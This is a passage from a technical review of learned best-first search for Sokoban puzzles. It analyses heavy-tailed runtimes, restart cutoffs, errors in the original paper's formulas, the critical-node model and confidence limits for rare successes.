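| PHS\* | 28.5 | 40.1 | 46.2 |
| (*g* + *h*)/*p* | 32.4 | 43.3 | 50.0 |

The policy alone solved more levels with 1,000 expansions than depth and distance together solved with 32,000. Adding depth and distance to the policy raised the share of levels solved with 32,000 expansions from 44.6% to 50.0%. Adding only the distance helped at small expansion limits, but from 8,000 expansions on it solved fewer levels than the policy alone.

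The comparison probably used a subset of 312 of the 827 test levels, because all the percentages fit that number. The lowest, 0.32%, is one level in 312 but doesn't fit 827, where two or three levels would be 0.24% or 0.36%. With 312 levels, the policy alone would have solved 139, and depth and distance without the policy would have solved 78, a difference far too large to be chance. The new score would have solved 156 and PHS\* 144. If each score had been tested on its own random sample of 312 levels, a gap of 12 would be about one standard error. Using the same levels for both makes the comparison more precise, but the advantage over PHS\* is still uncertain.

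The experiments also compare scores rather than complete methods. Orseau and Lelis trained a separate network for each method on the solutions it found, whereas here every score had to be computed with a network trained on Sokolution's solutions.

### Recognising dead ends

To find out why the policy helped more than the distance estimate, Feng and colleagues sampled 2,000 positions from each set and used Sokolution to identify the moves that led to dead ends. The policy passed the test in a position if it gave the solution's next move a higher probability than any move into a dead end. The distance estimate passed if it was lower after the solution's move than after any move into a dead end.

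| Set | Policy | Distance estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 93% | 41% |
| Test | 81% | 38% |
| Hard | 68% | 37% |

Random guessing would pass half the time in positions with one dead-end move and a third of the time in positions with two. The distance estimate therefore seems to have been little or no better than guessing, even on levels from its training set.

A possible reason is that every training position lies on a solution, so the network was never trained on a dead end labeled with its true distance, which is infinite. Such a network may estimate that pushing a box into a corner beside a goal brings the puzzle closer to a solution. The policy learned from the same positions, but each example also trained it to give low probabilities to the three moves that the solution did not use, some of which led to dead ends.

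The policy's accuracy falls by 25 points from the training set to the hard set. On the hard levels, it preferred a move into a dead end in almost a third of the positions tested. (Sokolution had solved none of the hard levels, so the solutions for this test must have come from elsewhere, probably from the learned search itself. The accuracy on levels that no program had solved could be lower.)

### Comparison with a conventional solver

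Feng and colleagues ran their search and Sokolution on eight processor cores, without a graphics card, for up to ten minutes per level. The averages below cover only solved levels.

| Solver and set | Expansions | Seconds | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolution, training set | 191,436 | 310 | 100% |
| Learned search, training set | 13,776 | 370 | 93% |
| Sokolution, hard set | – | – | 0% |
| Learned search, hard set | 18,651 | 537 | 69% |

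The learned search expanded 37 nodes per second, compared with Sokolution's 618, because it had to run the network so often. It still solved about 95 of the 137 hard levels in ten minutes, though Sokolution had solved none of them in two hours.

They conclude that the network gives much better guidance than Sokolution's hand-designed rules. The result on the hard set does show that the network learned something those rules lack. But their choice of levels fixed Sokolution's scores in advance, because the hard set contains only levels that Sokolution failed to solve and the test set only levels that it solved within ten minutes. On the test set, the learned search solved only half of the levels within 32,000 expansions, which took it 14.5 minutes.

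Which levels count as "hard" also depends on the version of Sokolution they used, which they do not specify. Sokoban Solver Statistics' *Open Test Suite* (2024) lists results for ten versions on 4,762 levels with a ten-minute limit. Version 5.0 left 546 levels unsolved, and version 6.33 left 194, though on a newer computer. In Sokoban Solver Statistics' *Open Test Suite* (2025), version 7.32 solved 9,556 of 10,083 levels, and another conventional solver, Festival, solved 9,636. These collections differ from the one in the 2022 study, but a current solver would probably solve some of the 137 hard levels.

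More strangely, the learned search did better on the hard set than on the test set, although the test levels were much easier for Sokolution. It solved 69% of the hard levels in ten minutes, enough time for about 20,000 expansions. On the test set, it solved 46.2% within 16,000 expansions and 50.0% within 32,000.

The number of expansions per solved level doesn't match either. The test set figures (32.4% of levels took at most 1,000 expansions, another 1.9% at most 2,000, and so on) imply an average of at most about 5,200 for solved levels. The average was 13,776 on the training set and 18,651 on the hard set, despite the lower limit. The two experiments may have used different search settings, or the test subset may have been unusual. Feng and colleagues do not explain the difference, so it isn't safe to treat the two sets of results as coming from the same search.

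### Two hundred runs per level

About 31% of the hard levels remained unsolved after ten minutes. Feng and colleagues noticed the left heavy tails when they gave these levels more time, and then made 200 runs per level. On the eight cores used for the solver comparison, 200 runs that reached the limit of 300,000 expansions would take almost 19 days, so they show results for a random tenth of the training and test sets. Together with the hard set, this gives roughly 960 levels, although the paper's introduction refers to runtime distributions on more than 10,000.

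On the paper's plot of failure rate against the average runtime of successful runs, most training levels had neither kind of heavy tail, and the rest were split about equally between left and right. On the hard set, right heavy tails were much less common and left heavy tails were more common. The paper suggests that left heavy tails become more frequent as levels become harder.

They do not say how many levels fell into each area. If the searches were comparable, the solver comparison gives a rough upper limit on the number of left heavy-tailed levels in the hard set. A left heavy-tailed level fails in more than 90% of runs, so if such levels made up more than about 34% of the hard set, a single run per level would be expected to solve less than 69% of the set, even if it solved all the others. So probably no more than about 47 of the 137 levels were left heavy-tailed.

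Both axes of the plot matter, because a high failure rate alone does not indicate a left heavy tail. For example, if a level's runtimes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten million expansions, about 3% of runs finish within 300,000. The failure rate of 97% is well above the 90% threshold, but restarts don't help. The successful runs would be spread almost evenly between 0 and 300,000 expansions, with an average of about 150,000. Restarts help a great deal on a level where the successful runs take only a few thousand expansions.

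Feng and colleagues did not fit a distribution to the short runs or compare them with an exponential distribution. A level with no successes in 200 runs also cannot appear on the plot, because it has no average successful runtime. Its true success rate might be one in 1,000 or zero.

### Estimating the best cutoff from 200 runs

To estimate what restarts would save, Feng and colleagues use the list *S* of runtimes observed on a level. For each runtime *u* in the list, they calculate the cost of restarting after *u* expansions, and they choose the *u* with the lowest cost:

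$$t^S = \underset{u \in S}{\arg\min}\ \frac{u\,|S|}{|\{v \in S : v \le u\}|}, \qquad l^S = \frac{t^S\,|S|}{|\{v \in S : v \le t^S\}|}.$$

Here |*S*| is the number of runs, and the other count is the number that finished within *u* expansions. Dividing that count by |*S*| estimates *q*, so the formula is the upper bound *c*/*q* from the theory of restarts. Only observed runtimes need to be checked as cutoffs, because a cutoff between two of them allows more expansions than the lower one, but no more runs finish.

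Suppose six of 200 runs succeed, after 900, 1,100, 1,500, 2,400, 6,000 and 40,000 expansions, and the other 194 reach the limit of 300,000. The last column counts the expansions each successful run actually used instead of the full cutoff.

| Cutoff | Successes | Cost by the formula | Cost with actual lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| 1,100 | 2 | 110,000 | 109,900 |
| 1,500 | 3 | 100,000 | 99,700 |
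| 2,400 | 4 | 120,000 | 119,100 |
| 6,000 | 5 | 240,000 | 236,400 |
| 40,000 | 6 | 1.33 million | 1.30 million |
| 300,000 | 6 | 10 million | 9.7 million |

The best cutoff is 1,500 expansions, which gives an expected total of 100,000. Repeating full-length runs until one succeeds would take about 9.7 million, or 97 times as many.

Feng and colleagues instead compare the restart cost with the capped sample mean. This understates the saving, because the capped mean is the average cost of one run, which will probably fail, while the restart cost is the expected cost of a solution. In this example, the capped mean is about 291,000 and the restart cost is 100,000, so restarts seem to save only a factor of three. Feng and colleagues report that restarts reduced the cost by orders of magnitude on both left and right heavy-tailed levels. The true saving on the left heavy-tailed levels must have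 been larger than they reported.

Recording failures as 300,000 also causes an error in the formula. At *u* = 300,000, the denominator counts all 200 runs, so the cost comes out as 300,000 instead of ten million. The example is unaffected because its minimum is 100,000. But if a level has a single success, after 2,000 expansions, the correct estimate is 400,000. The printed formula would instead give a minimum of 300,000 at a cutoff of 300,000, which is far too low a cost for that cutoff. Leaving failed runs out of the count fixes this, and Feng and colleagues may have done so in their code.

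### A cutoff chosen from a few successes

In the example, the choice of cutoff depends on three runs. If the runs that succeeded after 900 and 1,100 expansions had failed instead, the best cutoff would be 2,400 and the estimated search effort would be 240,000 expansions. Two of the 200 runs therefore change the estimate by a factor of 2.4.

The estimate also tends to be too low, because the formula searches for the cutoff that looks best in the same runs that it uses to calculate the cost. Suppose that runtimes are exponential with mean *m*, so that the true cost is *m* whatever the cutoff. The shortest of 200 runs takes *m*/200 expansions on average, and the formula multiplies its length by 200. The product is again exponentially distributed with mean *m*, so it is less than *m*/2 with probability

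$$1 - e^{-1/2} \approx 0.39.$$

In at least 39% of such samples, the formula would therefore show restarts cutting the search effort by more than half, even though they make no difference. This can't happen on easy levels, because no run can be shorter than the solution. But when the mean is ten million expansions, the shortest of 200 runs would take about 50,000 on average, far more than the number of moves in most solutions.

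An experimenter can avoid this bias by choosing the cutoff from 100 of the runs and estimating its success rate from the other 100. On a level with six successes, each half would have about three, so the estimate would be unbiased but very imprecise. Fresh runs at the chosen cutoff would be a better check and would add little computation. In the example, 1,000 more runs of 1,500 expansions would take at most 1.5 million expansions, compared with 58 million for the first 200 runs.

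### The universal strategy

Feng and colleagues also estimate the cost of the universal sequence of cutoffs, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. Let *T*<sub>*i*</sub> be the *i*-th cutoff and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> the expected cost from that point on. They print the recursion

$$a_i = T_i + a_{i+1}\,\frac{|S|}{|\{v \in S : v > T_i\}|}.$$

The fraction appears to be upside down. The search needs the later runs only if the current one fails, so *a*<sub>*i*+1</sub> should be multiplied by the share of runs longer than *T*<sub>*i*</sub>:

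$$a_i = T_i + a_{i+1}\,\frac{|\{v \in S : v > T_i\}|}{|S|}.$$

If 80 of 200 runs finish within *T*<sub>*i*</sub>, the correct factor is 0.6. The printed factor is 1.67, so a higher chance of success would increase the expected runtime.

The printed fraction is probably only a misprint. It would make *a*<sub>1</sub> at least about ten million, the sum of all the cutoffs before the sequence passes 300,000. Feng and colleagues could not have used that formula to get their results, because they report that on heavy-tailed levels the universal strategy's runtime was far below the sample mean, which cannot exceed 300,000.

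With the corrected recursion, the universal strategy takes about 736,000 expansions on the example level. That is seven times the cost of the best cutoff but only a thirteenth of the cost of repeated full-length runs. Next to the capped sample mean of 291,000, it would wrongly look like a loss. (On light-tailed levels, where Feng and colleagues found that it increased the cost, the loss is real.)

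Many of the 736,000 expansions occur in runs that are too short to contain a solution. A simple way to reduce this waste is to multiply the whole sequence by a fixed unit, as *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) does for a search in which a language model writes and revises heuristics. With a unit of 1,024 expansions, the expected number of expansions on the example level falls to about 273,000. However, if the unit is much larger than the useful cutoffs, every run will waste time.

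### One long run or several short ones

These estimates concern single levels, but Feng and colleagues also tested restarts on the whole test set. They divided a fixed number of expansions equally between several runs and counted a level as solved if any run solved it. A single long run was best when the total was small. From a total of about 2,000 expansions, two runs solved more levels than one, and from about 5,000, five runs solved more than two.

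At both of these points, the better strategy used runs of about 1,000 expansions. The earlier comparison of scores suggests why short runs are enough. A single run solved 32.4% of levels within 1,000 expansions and 34.3% within 2,000, so the second thousand added only 1.9 percentage points. If the two experiments are comparable, a fresh run of 1,000 expansions would add more than that by solving just 3% of the levels on which the first run failed.

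This supports the advice to restart, but it isn't separate evidence of left heavy tails. The extra levels could be ones that most runs solve, where the first run was unlucky, or left heavy-tailed ones, where the second run was lucky. With a 4% success rate per run, five runs solve a level only 18% of the time, so five restarts would show little of the benefit possible with a left heavy tail. Feng and colleagues also predict that frequent restarts will help more on harder levels, but this test did not include the hard set.

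### Later work and missing replications

Feng, Gomes and Selman soon used short runs in another system, described in *Graph Value Iteration* (2022). They divided the search on each Sokoban level into runs of at most 20,000 expansions and cited heavy-tailed runtimes as the reason. They did not measure the left tail again.

The method adds failed searches to the training data. After a failed run, it keeps the network's distance estimates for the states still on the waiting list. It then works backwards and sets every other state's distance to one more than the lowest distance among its successors. If all the ways out of a region look long, the states inside it get higher estimates. Of 180 levels that specialised solvers could not solve, best-first search solved 143 when the network was trained only on solutions, 170 when 40% of the training examples came from failed searches, and none when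 all of them did.

*Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (2025), which studies learned distance estimates that never overestimate, cites the 2022 study. In *Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled made randomised robot motion planners at least three times faster in many cases by restarting them, but the heavy tails in that study came from unlucky long runs.

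No independent group appears to have repeated the measurements of left heavy tails, in Sokoban or elsewhere, so the evidence comes from one puzzle, one trained network and one dropout rate. Hoos suspected in 1999 that the amount of randomisation affected the tails found in SAT solvers, and the dropout rate could have a similar effect here. At a rate of 5%, a level might fail in all 200 runs because every run repeats the same mistake, while at 50% the guidance might be too poor for any run to succeed.

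The network may matter just as much. A second network, trained on the same solutions from different random starting weights, could make its worst mistakes in other positions. Another 200 runs per level with that network would show whether the same levels still had left heavy tails. If they did, the cause would probably be the levels or the training data. If other levels had them instead, a user could do better by switching between several networks than by restarting one.

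## Explaining the left tail by a few critical decisions

Feng and colleagues attribute left heavy tails to a small number of decisions. In their account, the network guides the search well through most of a solution, but at a few *critical nodes* a wrong choice leads into an exponentially large region with no nearby goal. A run is short only if every choice at a critical node is correct.

### The critical-node model

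The model is an abstract tree with a solution path whose length is polynomial in the instance size *n*, which excludes Sokoban levels whose shortest solutions are exponentially long. The number of critical nodes on the path is proportional to log *n*. The search picks the right child at each critical node with the same constant probability *p*, independently of the other critical nodes. A mistake at any other node adds only a polynomial number of expansions, because the score penalises depth and the search soon returns to the path.

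With *c* log<sub>2</sub> *n* critical nodes, the chance that a run passes all of them is

$$q = p^{\,c\log_2 n} = n^{-c\log_2(1/p)}.$$

This is a negative power of *n*, and both of Feng and colleagues' theorems follow from it.

Their first theorem is that a single run almost always takes exponential time on large instances. A run avoids this only if it passes every critical node, and *q* tends to 0 as *n* grows.

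Their second theorem is that restarts take polynomial expected time. A run that passes every critical node finishes within some polynomial number of expansions, say *n*<sup>*b*</sup>. If the user sets the cutoff there, the expected total is at most

$$\frac{n^b}{q} = n^{\,b + c\log_2(1/p)}.$$

The universal sequence of cutoffs adds only a logarithmic factor, so its expected cost is polynomial too.

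The theorems depend on different limits. The first needs the number of critical nodes to keep growing with *n*, since otherwise *q* would level off above zero. The second needs the number to grow no faster than log *n*. (The printed proof of the second theorem counts only the critical nodes before the first non-critical one. The argument above covers critical nodes anywhere on the path and reaches the same conclusion.)

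### Ten critical nodes

Suppose *n* = 1,024, *p* = 1/2 and there are log<sub>2</sub> *n* = 10 critical nodes. A run passes them all with probability 1/1,024. If the solution has 1,024 steps and a run without a serious mistake makes five expansions per step, it finishes within 5,120 expansions. Restarting at that cutoff takes about 1,024 runs on average, or at most 5.2 million expansions. If a wrong choice at a critical node leads to 2<sup>*n*/10</sup> states, or about 7 × 10<sup>30</sup>, a run without a cutoff has a 99.9% chance of having to search that many.

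Suppose instead that 1% of the *n* steps are critical. This makes almost no difference at *n* = 1,024, but the two cases soon diverge as *n* grows.

| *n* | Critical nodes: log<sub>2</sub> *n* | Runs needed | Critical nodes: 1% of *n* | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 2,048 | 11 | 2,048 | 20 | 1.0 million |
| 4,096 | 12 | 4,096 | 41 | 2.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
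| 8,192 | 13 | 8,192 | 82 | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

With a fixed fraction of critical steps, the number of runs grows as 2<sup>*n*/100</sup>, so restarts no longer take polynomial time. Restarts may still be faster than a single run, as they are on random 3-SAT, but only by making the exponent smaller. Williams and colleagues note the same limit for backdoors. Their restart strategy stops being polynomial if the number of backdoor variables grows faster than log *n*.

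The number of critical nodes is not the only thing that matters. If step *i* has a chance *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of avoiding a disaster, then

$$\ln\frac{1}{q} = \sum_i \ln\frac{1}{p_i},$$

and restarts take polynomial time if this sum grows no faster than log *n*. Ten even chances give about the same *q* as 1,000 steps that each carry a 0.7% risk. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that a few decisions are responsible.

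### Comparison with the imbalanced tree

In the imbalanced tree of Chen and colleagues, a run becomes easy as soon as it makes one right pick. In the critical-node model, a run becomes hopeless as soon as it makes one wrong choice. With even chances, half of all runs in the imbalanced tree make the right pick immediately, and one in 1,024 misses ten times in a row and becomes very long. With ten critical nodes, one run in 1,024 makes ten right choices in a row and stays short. (The letter *p* also changes meaning, from the chance of a miss in the older model to the chance of a right choice in the newer one.)

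Feng and colleagues trace the difference to the order of decisions. A SAT solver can set variables in any order, so it may reach an important one early. A planner has to choose actions in order from the start state and cannot skip a critical decision on its path.

The imbalanced tree also predicts more than the critical-node model does. It gives a power law whose exponent can be calculated from two measurable quantities, and the 2005 experiments on constraint problems confirmed the predicted exponent. For a single instance, the critical-node model gives only one number, *q*, and Feng and colleagues did not measure *p* or count the critical nodes on any level. A comparable test of the critical-node model would estimate the chance of passing each critical node and compare the product of these chances with the success rate over complete runs.

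### What makes a node critical

A node isn't critical just because the network prefers the wrong action there. On the hard levels, the network preferred a move into a dead end in 32% of the positions tested. If every such mistake were fatal, a solution with 100 positions like these would have a success chance of 0.68<sup>100</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>−17</sup>. Search must therefore recover from most of them.

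Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving*, separate the two cases in a model of searches for computer-checked proofs. A wrong step either leads to a detour, after which the search returns and tries again, or to a trap from which it never returns. If each try succeeds with probability *s* and a wrong step is a trap with probability *a*, their assumptions imply that the chance of eventually passing the step is

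$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)a}.$$

If *s* = 0.01 and only 1% of mistakes are traps, the search gets past about half the time, compared with 1% of the time if every mistake is a trap. The *p* in the critical-node model is this overall chance of passing, which can be far higher than the probability the network gives to the right action.

Detours and traps also differ in that a larger budget can overcome detours but not traps. Ousherovitch and Tewari show that if a proof needs *L* steps and every mistake uses *κ* expansions, a budget of *N* is equivalent to only *L* + (*N* − *L*)/*κ*. With *L* = 100, *κ* = 10 and *N* = 1,000, this is 190, and more expansions can make up for the loss. Traps limit the success rate at any budget. An exponentially large dead region has almost the same effect, so the share of solved runs can stay flat between 2,000 and 300,000 expansions while a restart still helps.

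They also prove that a demonstrated proof doesn't contain enough information to tell the cases apart. Two problems can have the same proof steps, with the same network probability for each step, yet differ in what happens after a mistake. The same is true of Sokolution's solutions, so finding critical nodes requires running the search from the wrong choices.

### Search graphs and dead subtrees

Feng and colleagues support the model with two kinds of evidence. They drew the search graphs of two runs they describe as typical and marked the critical nodes. At most nodes on the solution path, the search either went straight to the right child or first expanded a wrong subtree of fewer than five nodes. Critical nodes were extremely rare, but each led to a large subtree with no nearby goal. The search also made long chains of moves with hardly any branching, such as walking around a box to reach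 the side it had to push from. Feng and colleagues suggest the network had learned such routines implicitly.

These graphs show that search effort can be concentrated in a few places. Cohen and Beck found something similar in search without a neural network, where the deepest local minimum in a run largely determined the total effort. But two graphs can't show how many critical nodes a level usually has, or how that number grows.

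The second kind of evidence covers more levels. Feng and colleagues found every dead subtree (one with no nearby goal) in 300 randomly chosen solved levels from the test set and counted the number of each size. On log-log axes, the points lay close to a straight line, with large subtrees much rarer than small ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that the plot confirms the model and that critical nodes have "logarithmic occurrence".

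The plot doesn't support that conclusion. A straight line on log-log axes means the number of subtrees falls as a power of their size. The plot doesn't show how the number of critical nodes per level changes with *n*, because it combines levels of different sizes into one count. It also has no gap between small detours and exponential traps, so it gives no natural cutoff in subtree size for calling a node critical.

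In fact, a straight line fits a right heavy tail at least as well. Suppose that each step of a solution has a chance of 1/*s* of leading into a dead subtree larger than *s*, independently of the other steps. On a path of 1,000 steps, the chance of avoiding every subtree larger than 10,000 is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.90.$$

About 90% of runs would then need roughly 10,000 expansions, and a few would need far more. Most runs would fail only if huge subtrees were more common than the line predicts, or if certain steps were much riskier than others.

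Counting subtrees only in solved levels makes such an excess hard to see, because a run that enters a subtree too large to search within the limit doesn't solve the level, so that subtree is never counted. The levels also came from the test set, whereas left heavy tails were more common in the hard set. A better analysis would include failed runs on hard levels, treat subtrees still growing at the limit as censored, like unfinished runs, and plot the number of very large subtrees per level against the level's size.

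### Looking for critical nodes directly

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* presents a method that could locate critical nodes. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that repair software by reading files, editing code and running tests. After a failed attempt, they restored the state at various steps and let the model continue from each one many times. They estimated the chance of success at each step from the share of continuations that succeeded. They called a failure a cliff if at least half of the total loss in the chance of success occurred in a single drop, and erosion otherwise.

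| Model | Failed attempts | Cliffs | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47 | 17 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60 | 20 | 40 |

Under the critical-node model, every failure should be a cliff, because the chance of a short success drops to almost zero at the first wrong choice. Nearly two-thirds of the failures in this study were gradual, so the critical-node model would be a poor general account of how learned systems fail. This is only indirect evidence about Sokoban, because the software models didn't use best-first search, and Shen and colleagues chose tasks that were solved in two to six of eight attempts, so success was not rare. Part of the gradual loss also came from having fewer steps left.

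The same method would be easier to use in Sokoban, where a program can restore any state exactly. An experimenter could take a known solution to a left heavy-tailed level, pick 20 states along it, and run the search 200 times from each, with at most 2,000 expansions per run. At the speed Feng and colleagues report, this would take about two and a half days on eight processor cores.

If the level has four critical nodes with *p* = 1/2, about 6% of runs from the start state succeed. The rate doubles each time the starting point moves past a critical node and stays level in between. If 400 steps each carry a 0.7% risk of failure instead, the rate from the start is again about 6%, but it rises smoothly and reaches about 25% halfway along. A search that begins halfway doesn't have the earlier states on its waiting list, so the experiment would miss any effect those states have. The experimenter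 could check for this by restoring the list along with the state.

### Does the number of critical nodes grow as log *n*?

Feng and colleagues measured runtimes on a varied collection of levels, not on similar levels of increasing size. Their theorems concern what happens as *n* grows, so the 200 runs per level can't test them.

A left heavy tail on one level doesn't determine how many critical nodes the level has. Their rule requires a success rate below 10%, and 200 runs will probably produce no successes if the rate is much below 0.5%. This table shows how many critical nodes would give a success rate between those limits.

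| Chance of passing each node | Number of critical nodes |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 to 7 |
| 0.9 | 22 to 50 |

A single difficult decision is enough, and in that case log *n* plays no part.

A direct test would use levels of the same design at several sizes, with the network and amount of randomness held fixed. Log *q* would fall linearly with log *n* if *q* is polynomially small, and linearly with *n* if it is exponentially small. As the example with ten critical nodes shows, the sizes would have to span at least a factor of two, and preferably much more.

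The log *n* assumption can't hold for every family of levels. A designer could join *m* copies of a small level that has one critical decision, so that the player must solve all of them. The level's size and its number of critical decisions would then both grow in proportion to *m*, and *q* would shrink exponentially with *m*. The assumption is therefore about the levels people actually design, and perhaps only some of them.

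### When the network is confidently wrong

The model also assumes that *p* stays constant as levels grow. Larger levels may contain positions less like those in the training data, and the network may be confidently wrong in some of them. If *p* falls to 1/*n* at all ten critical nodes in the example with *n* = 1,024, *q* becomes

$$\left(\frac{1}{1024}\right)^{10} = 2^{-100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}.$$

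If dropout never changes the wrong choice at some unavoidable node, *p* is zero there and restarts will never find a short solution, even though the number of critical nodes is still log<sub>2</sub> *n*. If dropout changes the wrong choice only rarely at one node, and ten other critical nodes are ordinary, the number of runs needed would increase by a factor of about 500.

*Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) studies a worst-case version of this problem. It proves an exact condition for when restarts can guarantee success in searches whose random choices may depend on one another within certain limits. When the condition fails, for every restart policy there are permitted correlations under which the search never finishes, because each new attempt follows another endless path. A mistake that persists whichever channels dropout removes would have the same effect, even though dropout's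 correlations aren't adversarial.

Outcomes at critical nodes may also be correlated within a run. Two critical positions might involve the same arrangement of boxes, so whatever makes the network right about one also makes it right about the other. If the run has an even chance of passing each node and the outcomes are perfectly correlated, it passes both with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4. Such correlation would make short runs more common than the model predicts. To detect it, an experimenter could restart each run just before the second node with the same dropped channels, then check whether runs that passed the first node pass the second more often than runs that failed the first.

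### Could the expansion limit create the pattern?

As the previous section showed, a level with exponential runtimes and a very large mean can pass the 90% rule even though restarts don't help. A level can have such runtimes without having any critical nodes.

The runtimes of successful runs distinguish levels where restarts help from levels where they don't. *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* (2021) derives the slope of the exact test for whether restarts help. The sign of the slope depends on whether an unfinished run's current success rate is above or below 1/*E*[*T*], where *E*[*T*] is the mean runtime. Under an exponential distribution, the two are always equal. Comparing the success rates early and late in the runs is therefore enough.

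On the example level from the previous section, five of 200 runs succeeded within 6,000 expansions and one more succeeded after 40,000. The success rate was 4.2 per million expansions during the first 6,000 expansions of each run and 0.017 per million afterward, a ratio of about 240. If each of the six successes were equally likely to occur at any point in 300,000 expansions, the chance that at least five would fall within the first 6,000 is about one in 50 million. Feng and colleagues already have the data to make this comparison on every level with several successes.

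Levels with only one or two successes would need longer runs. If the mean is ten million expansions, about five of 20 runs with a limit of three million should succeed. If a few early decisions settle the outcome, extending the limit should add almost no successes, and probably no more than one or two of the 20 runs would succeed. These runs would take about 19 days per level on eight cores, so the test is practical only for a small sample of levels.

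### Could dropout create the pattern?

Feng and colleagues credit the policy with steering the search past exponential subtrees. Noise alone couldn't produce the short successes, because the chance of picking 300 particular moves in a row at random from four directions is 4<sup>−300</sup>, so the policy must be right, or nearly right, at most steps. But dropout could cause the failures. The complete network might solve a level every time, while randomly removing 30% of the channels disrupts it in most runs, in which case the left tail would result from noise added by the experiment.

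To test this, an experimenter could run the complete network once on each left heavy-tailed level, then make 200 runs at each of several dropout rates. If dropout causes the failures, the success rate should rise towards 100% as the dropout rate falls to zero. If dropout sometimes corrects a confident mistake, the complete network should fail, and the success rate should be highest at some intermediate dropout rate. Feng and colleagues found that 30% gave the best overall performance, which fits the second possibility, but they did not report results separately for the left heavy-tailed levels.

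Earlier experiments with hand-designed guidance suggest that noise doesn't always create a left tail. Cohen and Beck measured the weight of the tails with L-kurtosis, which is about 0.12 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. With 5% noise in the distance estimate, L-kurtosis was 0.03 on their most constrained delivery problem and −0.07 on their most constrained problem about robots collecting samples. Making half of all expansions random on the delivery problem raised it to 0.25, because the longest runs became longer. The amount and kind of noise can therefore change the tail, which is a good reason to repeat the Sokoban experiment with another source of randomness, such as small random changes to the distance estimate.

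### Could the levels create the pattern?

People often design puzzles around a few important moves. If the 10,871 levels have this structure, any reasonably good solver may face a few critical decisions in them, and left heavy tails would depend less on neural guidance than the 2022 paper suggests. Feng and colleagues accept part of this explanation, attributing the tails both to the structure of practical instances and to how the network generalises.

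An experiment to separate these causes would need two sets of levels, one human-designed and one computer-generated. The sets would be matched for board size, number of boxes, solution length and difficulty for a conventional solver. A neural search and a randomised search with hand-designed estimates would each run 200 times on every level.

If the left tails appear on human-designed levels with both kinds of guidance, the levels are probably the main cause. If they appear on both sets of levels but only with neural guidance, the network is probably the main cause. If they appear only with neural guidance on human-designed levels, the network may have learned to handle routine moves so well that only the designers' difficult decisions remain. The network would need training on both kinds of level, because otherwise it could fail on unfamiliar levels for reasons unrelated to their structure.

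The critical-node model doesn't depend on where critical nodes come from, so it could be correct in any of these cases. Evidence for critical nodes would therefore not show that the policy network causes the tail.

### What "heavy" can mean on the left

The standard power-law definition of "heavy" applies to the right tail because runtimes there can grow without limit. It does not apply to the left tail because a positive variable cannot fall below zero, and a search's runtime cannot fall below the length of the shortest solution.

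Replacing the runtime *T* with its inverse, 1/*T*, turns very short runs into very large values. If *F*(*x*) ≈ *Cx*<sup>*β*</sup> for small *x*, then

$$P\!\left(\frac{1}{T} > r\right) = F\!\left(\frac{1}{r}\right) \approx C r^{-\beta},$$

which has the form of a heavy right tail. But Hoos's objection to the early claims about left tails applies to this definition too. An exponential distribution would qualify as heavy, with an infinite mean for 1/*T*.

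Short runs can't dominate the mean either, because runs that finish within *c* expansions contribute at most *cF*(*c*) to it. On the invented level from the opening section, where 4% of runs finish within 2,000 expansions, that contribution is at most 80, while the mean is at least 288,000. Unlike a heavy right tail, which can change the mean enormously, a left tail mainly changes how many expansions a search with restarts needs.

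The two theorems suggest a definition for a family of instances. The left tail is heavy if there are constants *a* and *b* for which

$$P(T_n \le n^a) \ge n^{-b}$$

on all large instances, while the probability that a run finishes within any given polynomial number of expansions tends to zero. This captures the difference between polynomially and exponentially rare success, but it has no meaning for a single level.

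For a single level, the failure rate is less informative than the expected total runtime of repeated full-length runs divided by the expected total runtime at the best cutoff. This ratio is 1 for an exponential distribution and 97 for the example with six successes. Unlike the 90% rule, it measures how much a user gains from the short runs.

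## Estimating and forecasting rare success, 2018 to 2026

The gain from restarts depends on *q*, the chance that one run succeeds within the cutoff. Two hundred runs are plenty to measure a *q* of 50%, but if *q* is 1%, they produce two successes on average and sometimes none.

### What 200 runs reveal about *q*

If runs are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 200 runs, this gives:

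| True *q* | Chance of no success in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 37% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 1.5% | 5% |
| 2% | 2% |

A level with a *q* of 0.5% would therefore look unsolvable in 37% of such experiments, even though restarts would solve it in 200 runs on average.

After *n* failures and no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit is the largest *q* that would still give this result at least 5% of the time:

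$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 200 runs, the limit is about 1.5%. Over many repetitions of the experiment, limits calculated this way would be at least as high as the true *q* at least 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that *q* is below 1.5% on this particular level, because that probability also depends on how common such levels are.

Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000 failed runs. At the speed of Feng and colleagues' search, 3,000 runs of 300,000 expansions would take about nine months on eight processor cores, while 3,000 runs of 2,000 expansions would take less than two days. The shorter runs give an upper limit only for the chance of success within 2,000 expansions, which is the chance that matters for restarts at that cutoff.

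Combining levels doesn't remove the problem. If all 200 attempts fail on each of 20 levels, and every level has the same *q*, then *q* is probably below 0.075%. But if *q* varies between levels, it could still be 1% on one of them.

A success rate estimated from a few successes is also very uncertain. The next table gives exact 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals for 200 runs.

| Successes | Estimate of *q* | 95% interval | Runs needed on average |
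|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.01% to 2.8% | 36 to 7,900 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.31% to 4.3% | 23 to 320 |
| 6 | 3% | 1.1% to 6.4% | 16 to 90 |
| 20 | 10% | 6.2% to 15% | 7 to 16 |

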